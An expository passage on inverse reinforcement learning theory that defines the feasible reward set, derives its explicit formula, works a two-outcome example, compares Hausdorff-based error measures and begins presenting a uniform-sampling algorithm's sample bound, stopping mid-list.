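# How Many Samples It Takes to Estimate the Feasible Reward Set in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

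## What is the feasible reward set, and why estimate all of it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a learner instead observes an expert, an agent that already behaves well, and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available. The recovered reward can help explain the expert's decisions. An engineer can also use it to train a machine for the same task in a different environment, where copying the expert's behaviour might be useless.

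Many different reward functions usually account for the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and proposed rules for picking one reward. Since 2021, a line of theoretical work has instead tried to estimate the feasible reward set, which is the collection of all rewards that fit the behaviour. The central question is how many observations a learner needs to estimate this set reliably.

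### Rewards, values and optimal behaviour

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes sequential decisions under uncertainty. It has $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$ stages. At stage $h$ the agent is in a state $s$, chooses an action $a$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'|s,a)$, which depends only on the current state, action and stage. If this probability can change between stages, the process is time-inhomogeneous. The states, actions, transition probabilities and horizon form an MDP without reward, written MDP\R. A reward function $r$, which assigns a number $r_h(s,a)$ to each state, action and stage, completes the MDP. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restrict rewards to the interval $[-1,1]$. This loses no generality, since dividing any bounded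 reward by a large enough constant brings it into that range.

A policy $\pi$ is a complete plan of behaviour: for every state and stage it fixes the probability $\pi_h(a|s)$ of each action. Two quantities measure how good a policy is under a given reward. The value function $V^\pi_h(s)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from stage $h$ onwards if it is in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together, working backwards from the end, where $V^\pi_{H+1}=0$:

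$$Q^\pi_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + p_hV^\pi_{h+1}(s,a), \qquad V^\pi_h(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a|s)\,Q^\pi_h(s,a).$$

Here $p_hV_{h+1}(s,a)$ is shorthand for the expected next-state value, $\sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s')$.

The difference $Q^\pi_h(s,a) - V^\pi_h(s)$ is the advantage of action $a$. An advantage of 0.2 means that taking $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$ earns 0.2 more reward, in expectation, than following $\pi$ throughout. A policy is optimal if no action has a positive advantage in any state at any stage. This condition covers only single deviations, but it implies that longer ones don't help either. At the last stage, $H$, only one action remains, so no deviation can improve on $\pi$. The best continuation from stage $H-1$ is therefore worth $V^\pi_H$, and the most the agent can achieve at that stage is the largest $Q^\pi_{H-1}(s,a)$, which by assumption is at most $V^\pi_{H-1}(s)$.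 The same argument applies to each earlier stage, back to stage 1.

The test covers every state, including states that the policy would never reach from its usual starting point. An expert that would choose a suboptimal action in one of those states fails the test.

An IRL problem consists of an MDP without a reward function and an expert's policy $\pi^E$. The basic theory assumes that this policy is optimal for some reward function, which the learner never sees.

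### One behaviour, many rewards

The simplest source of ambiguity is that a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits any expert. Under a constant reward, all policies have the same value, so every action has zero advantage and every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

Scale is a second source of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every advantage by the same number. This preserves the advantages' signs, so the set of optimal policies does not change. An observer therefore cannot tell from the expert's behaviour how much it cares about its task.

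Shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi_h(s)$ of state and stage, with $\Phi_{H+1}=0$, and change the reward to

$$r'_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + p_h\Phi_{h+1}(s,a) - \Phi_h(s).$$

Each step subtracts the current state's potential $\Phi_h(s)$ from the reward and adds the next state's potential. Along any trajectory, all of these terms cancel except the first, so the total reward from state $s$ at stage $h$ changes by exactly $-\Phi_h(s)$. The agent is already in $s$ and cannot influence that amount, so every policy's value in $s$ shifts equally and no comparison between actions changes. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for discounted problems, which have no last stage and weight later rewards less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short version of the cancelling argument. The finite-horizon formula needs a potential that varies with time as well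 as state, which Devlin and Kudenko introduced in 2012, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025).

An expert's behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward, even up to scale and shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a theorem that, apart from positive rescaling and adding a constant, potential-based shaping is the only change to a transition-based reward that preserves the optimal policies without further assumptions about transitions or rewards. But the IRL learner sees only one policy in one environment, and far more rewards are consistent with that. For example, if the expert never takes some action, lowering that action's reward by any amount keeps the expert optimal. As *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) notes in discussing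 transfer, seeing the expert choose an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how bad the others are. Two rewards that both make the expert's policy optimal in one environment can therefore have different optimal policies in another.

### Picking one reward, or putting the choice off

Early methods added a rule to select a single reward. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that make the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, which turns the search into a linear programme that standard software can solve efficiently. Maximum margin planning, from 2006, takes a similar approach. Maximum entropy IRL, from 2008, models the expert as favouring courses of action with higher reward but otherwise behaving as randomly as the demonstrations allow. Under that assumption, how often the expert makes a choice is evidence of how good the choice is. Other methods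 match summary features of the expert's behaviour or put a prior probability over rewards.

All of these rules can be reasonable, but none of them comes from the data. Two algorithms with different rules can return different rewards from identical demonstrations, and more demonstrations in the same environment may not settle which is right. This makes it harder to measure how difficult IRL is, because an algorithm's error combines the effect of its selection rule with the learner's ignorance of the environment and the expert. According to Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, earlier theoretical evaluations relied on the strong assumption that the right reward is unique.

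Their 2021 paper separates the two. It treats an IRL algorithm as a choice function, which takes an IRL problem and returns one member of its feasible set, and then studies the set itself, leaving the choice function open. The set always contains the expert's own reward. It depends only on the environment and the expert's policy, so a learner that knew both perfectly would know the set perfectly, and any error comes from limited data. In *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later summary of this work, Metelli writes that the reformulation "postpones the selection of the reward function". Someone who wants to train a robot must still choose a reward eventually, and whether a good estimate of the set leads to a good choice from it is a separate problem.

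The idea of the feasible reward set predates 2021. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces it, in implicit form, to Ng and Russell, and credits the 2021 paper with the first analysis of how many samples it takes to estimate the set. The approach is still in use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds a feasible set from several demonstrators, all imperfect.

### The set as a list of inequalities

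In the finite-horizon setting the definition is short. A reward $r$ belongs to the feasible reward set $\mathcal{R}$ if all its entries lie in $[-1,1]$ and

$$Q^{\pi^E}_h(s,a;r) - V^{\pi^E}_h(s;r) \le 0 \quad \text{for every state } s,\ \text{action } a \text{ and stage } h.$$

In words, no action has a positive advantage over the expert's policy.

For actions the expert plays, the inequality becomes an equality. The value $V^{\pi^E}_h(s)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi^E}_h(s,a)$ weighted by the expert's action probabilities, so the advantages average to zero under the same weights. If no advantage is positive, then no played action can have a negative one. A reward is therefore feasible exactly when every played action has advantage zero and every unplayed action has advantage zero or less. An expert who mixes between two actions reveals that it is indifferent between them, but the feasible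 set is the same whether the mix is 50–50 or 99–1.

Ng and Russell wrote this condition out for the discounted case, with a reward $R$ that depends on the state alone. Relabel the actions so that the expert always plays $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The immediate reward is the same for all actions, so it drops out of the comparison, and the expert is optimal if and only if $a_1$ leads to at least as much expected next-state value as any other action: $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ in every state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, goes through these steps. Since the value of always playing $a_1$ is $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, the condition becomes

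$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

With the transition probabilities fixed, these are linear inequalities in the unknown $R$. The same is true with a finite horizon, because for a fixed policy each value is a weighted sum of rewards. So the feasible set is a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Any weighted average of two feasible rewards is therefore also feasible.

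This implicit form of the set makes it easy to test whether a particular reward belongs, since the learner can compute the expert's values backwards and check the signs. It is much harder to see how the whole set changes when the transition probabilities change slightly, because those probabilities appear inside a matrix inverse in the discounted case and multiply one another across stages in the finite-horizon case. The theory has to account for such changes because a learner working from samples always has slightly wrong probabilities.

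### The set as a formula

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues replaced the inequalities with a formula that generates every feasible reward, and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carried it over to a finite horizon. A reward makes the expert optimal if and only if there are numbers $A_h(s,a) \ge 0$ and $V_h(s)$, with $V_{H+1}=0$, such that for every $s$, $a$ and $h$

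$$r_h(s,a) = -A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\} + V_h(s) - p_hV_{h+1}(s,a).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the expert never plays $a$ in that state and stage, and 0 otherwise. (Lindner and colleagues' printed version has a misprinted plus sign before the next-state term; the 2023 paper has the minus.) The feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ consists of those rewards that also lie in $[-1,1]$.

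The formula is a base reward plus a shaping term. The base reward is the simplest one that makes the expert optimal: zero for the actions the expert plays and a penalty of $A_h(s,a)$ for each action it does not play. Shaping this reward with the potential $\Phi=-V$ adds $V_h - p_hV_{h+1}$ and does not change how actions compare. Every reward built this way makes the expert optimal and, less obviously, every reward that makes the expert optimal has this form. Both directions have short proofs.

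Suppose first that the expert is optimal under $r$. Take $V_h(s)$ to be the expert's actual value $V^{\pi^E}_h(s;r)$, and take $A_h(s,a)$ to be $V^{\pi^E}_h(s;r)-Q^{\pi^E}_h(s,a;r)$, the shortfall from choosing $a$. The shortfall is minus the advantage, so it is never negative. The Bellman equation, after rearrangement, gives

$$r_h(s,a) = Q^{\pi^E}_h(s,a;r) - p_hV_{h+1}(s,a) = -A_h(s,a) + V_h(s) - p_hV_{h+1}(s,a).$$

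For actions the expert plays, the advantage is zero by the averaging argument above, so $A_h(s,a)=0$ and multiplying it by the indicator doesn't change it, which gives the formula.

Now suppose that somebody hands over arbitrary numbers $A_h(s,a)\ge0$ and $V_h(s)$, with $V_{H+1}=0$, and builds $r$ from them. Nothing yet guarantees that these $V_h$ have anything to do with the expert's values. They turn out to coincide with them, by induction from the last stage backwards. After the final stage both are zero. Assume that they agree at stage $h+1$. Then the expert's Q-function at stage $h$ is

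$$Q^{\pi^E}_h(s,a;r) = r_h(s,a) + p_hV_{h+1}(s,a) = -A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\} + V_h(s),$$

because the two next-state terms cancel. Averaging over the actions that the expert plays removes the first term, since the indicator is zero for each of them, and leaves $V^{\pi^E}_h(s;r)=V_h(s)$. The two agree at stage $h$ as well, hence at every stage. The advantage of each action is then $-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\}$, which is never positive, so the expert is optimal. This completes the proof.

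If every $A_h(s,a)$ is zero, the reward is pure shaping and every policy is optimal. The zero reward is the special case in which $V$ is also zero. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it plays one action in each state and stage, and $A_h(s,a)$ is strictly positive for every action it doesn't play, then the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

The formula also shows how little the expert's behaviour determines the reward. A reward consists of $SAH$ numbers. For a deterministic expert, these correspond one-to-one to $SH$ values and $SH(A-1)$ fines. Knowing the expert's whole policy leaves the values free and fixes only the signs of the fines. This rules out some rewards, but the feasible set still has the same dimension as the space of all rewards.

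Because rewards lie in $[-1,1]$, the absolute value of $V_h(s)$ is at most $H-h+1$, the number of stages left. A fine can be twice as large. At the last stage, for example, the fine is 2 if the played action has reward 1 and an unplayed action has reward $-1$. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli give $H-h+1$ as the limit for both, which would be correct if rewards were between 0 and 1.

The main benefit for estimation is that the two unknowns appear in separate terms. The expert's policy appears only in the indicator, where all that matters is which actions it ever plays. The transition probabilities appear only in $p_hV_{h+1}$, which is linear in $p_h$. An error in $p_h$ therefore changes the reward more when the values $V_{h+1}$ are larger, and they are largest when many stages remain.

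### A two-outcome example

A small example illustrates the feasible reward set. It has $H=2$, rewards in $[-1,1]$, two actions $a_0$ and $a_1$, and three states $s_0$, $s_+$ and $s_-$. The agent starts in $s_0$, where the expert plays $a_0$. This action leads to $s_+$ or $s_-$ with probability $1/2$ each. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_+$ with probability $1/2+\varepsilon'$ and to $s_-$ with probability $1/2-\varepsilon'$, for some small $\varepsilon'>0$. Both $s_+$ and $s_-$ are absorbing, so the agent never leaves them, and the expert plays $a_0$ there too. The example simplifies a construction that Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use to show that the problem is hard.

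Write $r(a_0)$ and $r(a_1)$ for the first-stage rewards of the two actions in $s_0$, and $r(s_+)$ and $r(s_-)$ for the second-stage rewards that the expert collects in the two outcome states. At the second stage nothing follows, so these last two are also the values of the outcome states. The Q-function in $s_0$ is

$$Q(a_0) = r(a_0) + \tfrac12 r(s_+) + \tfrac12 r(s_-), \qquad Q(a_1) = r(a_1) + \left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon'\right)r(s_+) + \left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon'\right)r(s_-).$$

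The expert's choice is optimal when $Q(a_0)\ge Q(a_1)$. The halves cancel, leaving

$$r(a_0) - r(a_1) \ \ge\ \varepsilon'\,\bigl(r(s_+) - r(s_-)\bigr).$$

The left side is what the expert gains immediately by choosing $a_0$, and the right side is what it gives up in the next stage. The full definition also imposes a condition at each of the other five combinations of state and stage, but each compares only two immediate rewards, because the two actions there either lead to the same future or are taken in the last stage.

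Let $\varepsilon'=0.1$, and suppose that $s_+$ and $s_-$ have the highest and lowest possible rewards, $r(s_+)=1$ and $r(s_-)=-1$. Choosing $a_0$ instead of $a_1$ lowers the probability of reaching $s_+$ by 0.1 and the expected next value by 0.2, so the expert's choice of $a_0$ is optimal only if its reward is at least 0.2 higher than that of $a_1$. If both actions have zero reward, the reward function is infeasible. If $a_0$ has reward 0.3 and $a_1$ has reward zero, it is feasible. In the formula, the value in $s_0$ is then $V=0.3$, the expected next value after $a_1$ is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, and the penalty for $a_1$ is $A=0.1$, which gives $a_1$ the correct reward, $-0.1+0.3-0.2=0$. If the rewards of $s_+$ and $s_-$ are swapped, the reward for $a_0$ can be up to 0.2 lower than that for $a_1$ and $a_0$ will still be optimal.

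The boundary of the set depends on $\varepsilon'$, which the learner cannot discover by watching the expert, because the expert always plays $a_0$. A learner that wrongly took the two actions to have identical consequences would set $\varepsilon'=0$ and accept the reward with $r(s_+)=1$, $r(s_-)=-1$ and no difference between the actions, even though that reward does not explain the behaviour. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may well prefer the treasure but avoid that path because the treasure is very hard to reach. To tell whether the expert prefers the carrot or is avoiding a difficult path, the learner has to find out what the paths are like, including the ones the expert rejects.

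### What the learner can ask, and what counts as success

The theory first assumes that the learner has a generative model, the most generous form of access. The learner can query the model at any state, action and stage $(s,a,h)$, as often as it likes, and each query returns a next state drawn from $p_h(\cdot|s,a)$ and an expert action drawn from $\pi^E_h(\cdot|s)$. In the two-outcome example, the learner could query $a_1$ in $s_0$ a thousand times and count how often the next state is $s_+$. Few real environments let a learner sample at a state without first reaching it, but the assumption separates the statistical problem from the problem of exploration.

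The learner estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency in the answers, and estimates the expert's policy the same way. Its estimate $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ of the feasible set is the exact feasible set of this estimated problem. In the example, if $s_+$ comes back 580 times out of 1,000, the learner's version of the condition has 0.08 in place of $\varepsilon'$.

Any finite sample can be unrepresentative, so a guarantee has to allow for some error and some chance of failure. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if on every IRL problem the distance between $\mathcal{R}$ and $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The learner chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$, whereas $\varepsilon'$ in the example is a property of the environment.) This distance is the largest gap between a reward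 in either set and the nearest reward in the other. The algorithm can choose each query based on earlier answers, and it decides when to stop. Its sample complexity is the number of queries it makes before stopping.

The results concern the worst case over IRL problems. An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm succeeds on every problem with a certain number of samples. A lower bound shows that every $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC algorithm needs at least a certain number of samples on some problem. If the two bounds match up to constants and logarithmic factors, they determine the minimax rate, which is the sample complexity of the best algorithm on its worst problem.

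## How is the error of an estimated reward set measured?

The true feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ and the learner's estimate $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ usually each contain infinitely many rewards. To score the estimate with a single number, the theory needs a base distance $d(r,\hat r)$ between two individual rewards and a rule that turns it into a distance between sets. The simplest base distance is the largest gap in any entry:

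$$d^G(r,\hat r) = \max_{s,a,h}\,|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|.$$

The G stands for "generative", after the generative model.

### The Hausdorff distance

For the rule, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use the Hausdorff distance, a standard way of comparing sets:

$$\mathcal{H}_d(\mathcal{R},\widehat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\Big\{\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \inf_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r,\hat r),\ \ \sup_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal{R}}}\ \inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d(r,\hat r)\ \Big\}.$$

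Each infimum is the distance from one reward to the nearest reward in the other set, and each supremum is the largest of these distances.

The left-hand term, the omission error, is large if some feasible reward, possibly the expert's own, is unlike every reward in the estimate. The right-hand term, the inclusion error, is large if the estimate contains a reward unlike any feasible one. Lindner and colleagues compare keeping the first error small to recall and keeping the second small to precision.

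Neither the omission error nor the inclusion error is enough alone. An estimate containing every reward in $[-1,1]$ has no omission error, which is why Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues added a second condition to their 2021 criterion. An estimate containing only the zero reward has no inclusion error, since zero is always feasible. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two errors, so it penalises both estimates.

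The distance $d^G$ between two sets is zero only if the sets are identical. This property requires the sets to be closed, meaning that they include their boundaries. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) makes this point about the related sets and distances that it studies.

### The distance in the two-outcome example

In the example from the previous section, with $\varepsilon'=0.1$, a reward is feasible if $r(a_0)-r(a_1)\ge 0.1\,(r(s_+)-r(s_-))$. A learner that wrongly sets $\varepsilon'=0$ uses the condition $\hat r(a_0)\ge\hat r(a_1)$ instead. The conditions at other states and stages are the same in both sets and do not affect the answer.

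The omission error is $\varepsilon'=0.1$. When $s_+$ has reward $-1$ and $s_-$ has reward 1, the true condition allows $r(a_1)$ to exceed $r(a_0)$ by at most $2\varepsilon'=0.2$, as with $r(a_0)=0.8$ and $r(a_1)=1$. The learner rejects this reward but accepts it once both entries are moved by 0.1, to 0.9, and no smaller change is enough.

The inclusion error is larger. Consider the reward

$$\hat r(a_0)=\hat r(a_1)=1,\qquad \hat r(s_+)=1,\qquad \hat r(s_-)=-1.$$

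The learner accepts it, but the true condition requires $a_0$ to have a reward at least 0.2 higher than $a_1$. How far away is the nearest feasible reward? Let $t$ be the largest change to any entry. The entry for $a_0$ is already at its maximum and can't rise, so the best repair lowers $r(a_1)$ to $1-t$ and moves the outcome rewards towards each other, to $1-t$ and $-1+t$. The condition is then

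$$t \ \ge\ \varepsilon'(2-2t), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t\ \ge\ \frac{2\varepsilon'}{1+2\varepsilon'} = \frac{0.2}{1.2} = \frac16.$$

The repaired reward gives 1 to $a_0$, $5/6$ to $a_1$, $5/6$ to $s_+$ and $-5/6$ to $s_-$. It lies on the boundary of the true set because $1-5/6$ and $0.1\times 10/6$ both equal $1/6$.

No other reward in the estimate is further from the true set. The learner's condition requires $\hat r(a_0) \ge \hat r(a_1)$, so changing these two rewards by at most $t$ can always give $a_0$ a lead of at least $t$. Changing the outcome rewards by at most $t$ can also reduce the required lead to $\varepsilon'(2-2t)$ or less. (If the reward of $s_+$ is lowered, the reward of the unplayed action there can be lowered too, so that the expert remains optimal in that state.) The inclusion error and the Hausdorff distance are therefore both $1/6$.

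The limit on rewards makes the required change larger here. If both actions had reward 0 instead of 1, $r(a_0)$ could rise while $r(a_1)$ fell, and a change of $\varepsilon'/(1+\varepsilon')=1/11$ would be enough. Better data reduce the distance. If the learner's estimate of $\varepsilon'$ is 0.08, as in the earlier illustration with 1,000 queries, the same calculation gives a distance of $1/30$.

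### Why rewards must be bounded

If rewards were unbounded, the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated feasible sets would be infinite whenever the sets differed, so a learner with very good estimates of the transition probabilities would score no better than one with very bad estimates. This happens because multiplying a feasible reward by any positive number gives another feasible reward. Suppose that some reward $r$ in the true set is at distance $c>0$ from the estimated set. Then $100r$ is also in the true set, and it is at distance $100c$, because if the estimated set had a member closer than that to $100r$, dividing that member by 100 would give another member closer than $c$ to $r$. The same argument works for any positive multiple of $r$, so the distance can be made as large as we like.

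*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) does work with unbounded rewards, but it pairs them with a different base distance.

Requiring rewards to lie in $[-1,1]$ makes proofs harder. A natural way to match a true reward with an estimated one is to keep its values $V_h$ and fines $A_h$ in the explicit formula and replace the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones. The new reward makes the expert optimal in the estimated environment, but it may lie outside $[-1,1]$ and so outside the estimated set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli give an example with two states and ten stages. The expert stays put and earns nothing in one state, and earns 1 per stage in the other. If the estimate swaps the probabilities of reaching the two states, the new reward for staying put at the first stage is $-9$. They divide the entire new reward by a number large enough to bring it back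 into range, which keeps the expert optimal but moves the reward a little further from the original.

When rewards lie in $[-1,1]$, both errors are at most 1 under $d^G$, because every feasible set contains the zero reward and no reward is more than 1 away from it. An estimate can reach this bound. In a problem with one state, one stage and two actions, suppose the expert plays $a_0$ but the learner believes it plays $a_1$. The reward with $r(a_0)=1$ and $r(a_1)=-1$ is feasible, and the nearest reward the learner accepts is zero for both actions, at distance 1.

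A target of $\varepsilon=1$ is therefore trivial, because a learner can meet it without making any queries. The formal definition of an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC algorithm in Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli allows any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 2, but only values below 1 require queries. This argument applies only when the feasible set is unrestricted. If a researcher accepts only rewards under which unplayed actions are worse by some minimum margin, the set no longer contains the zero reward and the ceiling of 1 no longer follows.

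### Three ways to compare two rewards

The Hausdorff distance is only as meaningful as the base distance inside it, a dependence that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) also notes. Someone who plans to train an agent on the estimated reward may not care about individual entries. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli therefore consider two more base distances. One is the largest gap in optimal Q-value, where $Q^*_h(s,a;r)$ is the total reward under $r$ from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards:

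$$d_{Q^*}(r,\hat r)=\max_{s,a,h}\,|Q^*_h(s,a;r)-Q^*_h(s,a;\hat r)|.$$

The other is the policy loss. An agent learns a policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for $\hat r$, and the policy loss is how much reward it gives up, measured by $r$. If several policies are optimal for $\hat r$, the worst one counts:

$$d_{V^*}(r,\hat r)=\sup_{\hat\pi\ \text{optimal for}\ \hat r}\ \max_{s,h}\,\bigl(V^*_h(s;r)-V^{\hat\pi}_h(s;r)\bigr).$$

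Both use the true transition probabilities.

These distances can differ for the same pair of rewards. Let $\hat r$ be the worst reward in the two-outcome example and $r$ the feasible reward nearest to it, and suppose that the two actions have equal rewards everywhere except in $s_0$ at the first stage. The largest difference between $\hat r$ and $r$ is $1/6$. For $a_1$ in $s_0$, the optimal Q-value is 1.2 under $\hat r$ and 1 under $r$, so the Q-value distance is 0.2. The policy loss is zero because an agent trained on $\hat r$ plays $a_1$ in $s_0$, where the two actions are equally good under $r$.

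The policy loss also depends on the order of the two rewards. An agent trained on $r$ might play $a_0$ instead, and would then lose 0.2 under $\hat r$.

### Converting between the distances

A guarantee in terms of $d^G$ implies guarantees in terms of the other two distances, with a loss proportional to the horizon.

**From reward to Q-value, the factor is $H$.** Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for $r$. Under $\hat r$, the best policy does at least as well as $\pi^*$, so

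$$Q^*_h(s,a;r)-Q^*_h(s,a;\hat r)\ \le\ Q^{\pi^*}_h(s,a;r)-Q^{\pi^*}_h(s,a;\hat r).$$

The right side compares the same policy in the same environment under two rewards. The agent visits the same states with the same probabilities, and the two rewards differ by at most $d^G(r,\hat r)$ at each of the $H-h+1$ remaining stages, so the total difference is at most $H\,d^G(r,\hat r)$. Swapping $r$ and $\hat r$ gives the same bound on the opposite difference.

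**From reward to policy loss, the factor is $2H$.** Let $\hat\pi$ be optimal for $\hat r$, and split its loss into three parts, leaving out the state and stage for brevity:

$$V^{\pi^*}(r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r) = \bigl[V^{\pi^*}(r)-V^{\pi^*}(\hat r)\bigr] + \bigl[V^{\pi^*}(\hat r)-V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\bigr] + \bigl[V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r)\bigr].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$. Each of the others compares one policy under two rewards, so it is at most $H\,d^G(r,\hat r)$ by the previous argument.

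**From Q-value to policy loss, the factor is also $2H$.** Write $\Delta$ for $d_{Q^*}(r,\hat r)$. In some state, let $a^*$ be the best action under $r$ and $\hat a$ an action that $\hat\pi$ plays, which is therefore best under $\hat r$. Then

$$Q^*(a^*;r)\ \le\ Q^*(a^*;\hat r)+\Delta\ \le\ Q^*(\hat a;\hat r)+\Delta\ \le\ Q^*(\hat a;r)+2\Delta.$$

An agent that plays $\hat a$ once and then acts optimally therefore loses at most $2\Delta$. It can make this mistake at each of the $H$ stages, so it loses at most $2H\Delta$ in total. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove the same bound with Bellman operators.

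Each inequality holds for every pair of rewards, so it also holds for the nearest match to any reward and for the worst case over the set. An $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC algorithm for $d^G$ is therefore $(H\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC for $d_{Q^*}$ and $(2H\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC for $d_{V^*}$. With ten stages, a reward error of at most 0.005 is enough to keep the policy loss at or below 0.1. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use these conversions to justify stating their sample bounds for $d^G$.

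The Q-value distance also bounds the reward distance. The Bellman equation gives $r_h(s,a)=Q^*_h(s,a;r)-p_hV^*_{h+1}(s,a;r)$, and neither term on the right changes by more than $\Delta$ when $\hat r$ replaces $r$, so $d^G\le 2\,d_{Q^*}$. The policy loss gives no such bound, because halving a reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged. The policy loss is then zero, even though the entries of the two rewards may differ by as much as $1/2$.

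### A weakness of the policy loss

A more serious problem with using the policy loss in the Hausdorff distance is that it makes the inclusion error zero for every estimate. For each estimated reward $\hat r$, the inclusion error uses the smallest loss that an agent trained on $\hat r$ has under any feasible reward $r$. That loss is always zero, because the zero reward is feasible and no policy loses anything under it.

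The omission error can be just as uninformative. Suppose the learner knows which actions the expert plays, and consider the reward that gives 1 to those actions and $-1$ to all others. This reward makes the expert optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so it is in every estimated set. An agent trained on it plays only the expert's actions, and such an agent is optimal under every truly feasible reward. The omission error is then also zero, even though the learner has learned nothing about the environment. This happens because imitating the expert is enough in the environment where the expert was already optimal.

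Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues avoid half of this problem by reversing the order of the rewards in their second condition. They measure how much an agent trained on a feasible reward loses under the estimated reward. The zero reward is then a poor match, since every policy is optimal for it and the loss is taken for the worst of them. If the agent will act in the same environment as the expert, this version of the inclusion error is the largest amount by which the expert falls short of optimal under any reward in the estimated set. In the two-outcome example, it is 0.2.

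### Checking one reward instead of all of them

Before 2023, the theory used a weaker criterion. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues mentioned the Hausdorff distance in a footnote, but their formal requirement concerns one reference reward from each set, $\bar r\in\mathcal{R}$ and $\check r\in\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$. For instance, $\bar r$ might be the expert's own reward and $\check r$ the reward that some IRL algorithm selects. In the notation of Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, the error is

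$$\max\Big\{\inf_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal{R}}} d(\bar r,\hat r),\ \inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d(r,\check r)\Big\}.$$

The 2021 paper used the Q-value distance, calculated in a known target environment that could differ from the expert's.

The Hausdorff distance is the largest value of this expression over all pairs of reference rewards. A small Hausdorff distance therefore guarantees a small error for any pair, but the sets can differ even when the error for one pair is small. In the two-outcome example, let both reference rewards be the reward with $r(a_0)=0.3$, $r(a_1)=0$, $r(s_+)=1$ and $r(s_-)=-1$. This reward satisfies both the true condition and the learner's, so the error is zero, although the Hausdorff distance under $d^G$ is $1/6$.

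Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli put the criterion of Lindner and colleagues in the same category. Its printed definition is stronger, since it requires a close match for each reward in both sets. But both conditions use the loss under the true reward, so the zero reward satisfies the condition meant to ensure precision.

The 2021 guarantee covers an arbitrary pair of reference rewards chosen before the samples are drawn, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole set. A 95% chance of success for each reward separately does not ensure a 95% chance of success for all rewards at once, because different samples can mislead the learner about different rewards.

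Suppose that an action leads to 100 possible next states, and that the learner's estimate of each probability is too high or too low by 0.002, more or less at random. If the next-state values are each 1 or $-1$ and were fixed before the learner drew its samples, most of the errors cancel and the expected value is off by about 0.02. But the Hausdorff distance also covers the reward whose next-state values are 1 wherever the estimate is too high and $-1$ wherever it is too low. For that reward, the errors add up to 0.2. Keeping this error small takes more samples when there are many states.

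## How many samples are enough?

A learner with a generative model can estimate the feasible reward set to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of queries of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove this for a very simple algorithm that queries every state, action and stage equally often, and they show that no algorithm can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. They call the algorithm US-IRL, for "UniformSampling-IRL". Earlier papers had already used it, but analysed it under weaker criteria.

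### The algorithm

The analysis assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy, so the transition probabilities are all it has to estimate. It works in rounds:

1. Query the generative model once at every combination of state, action and stage. A round therefore costs $SAH$ queries.
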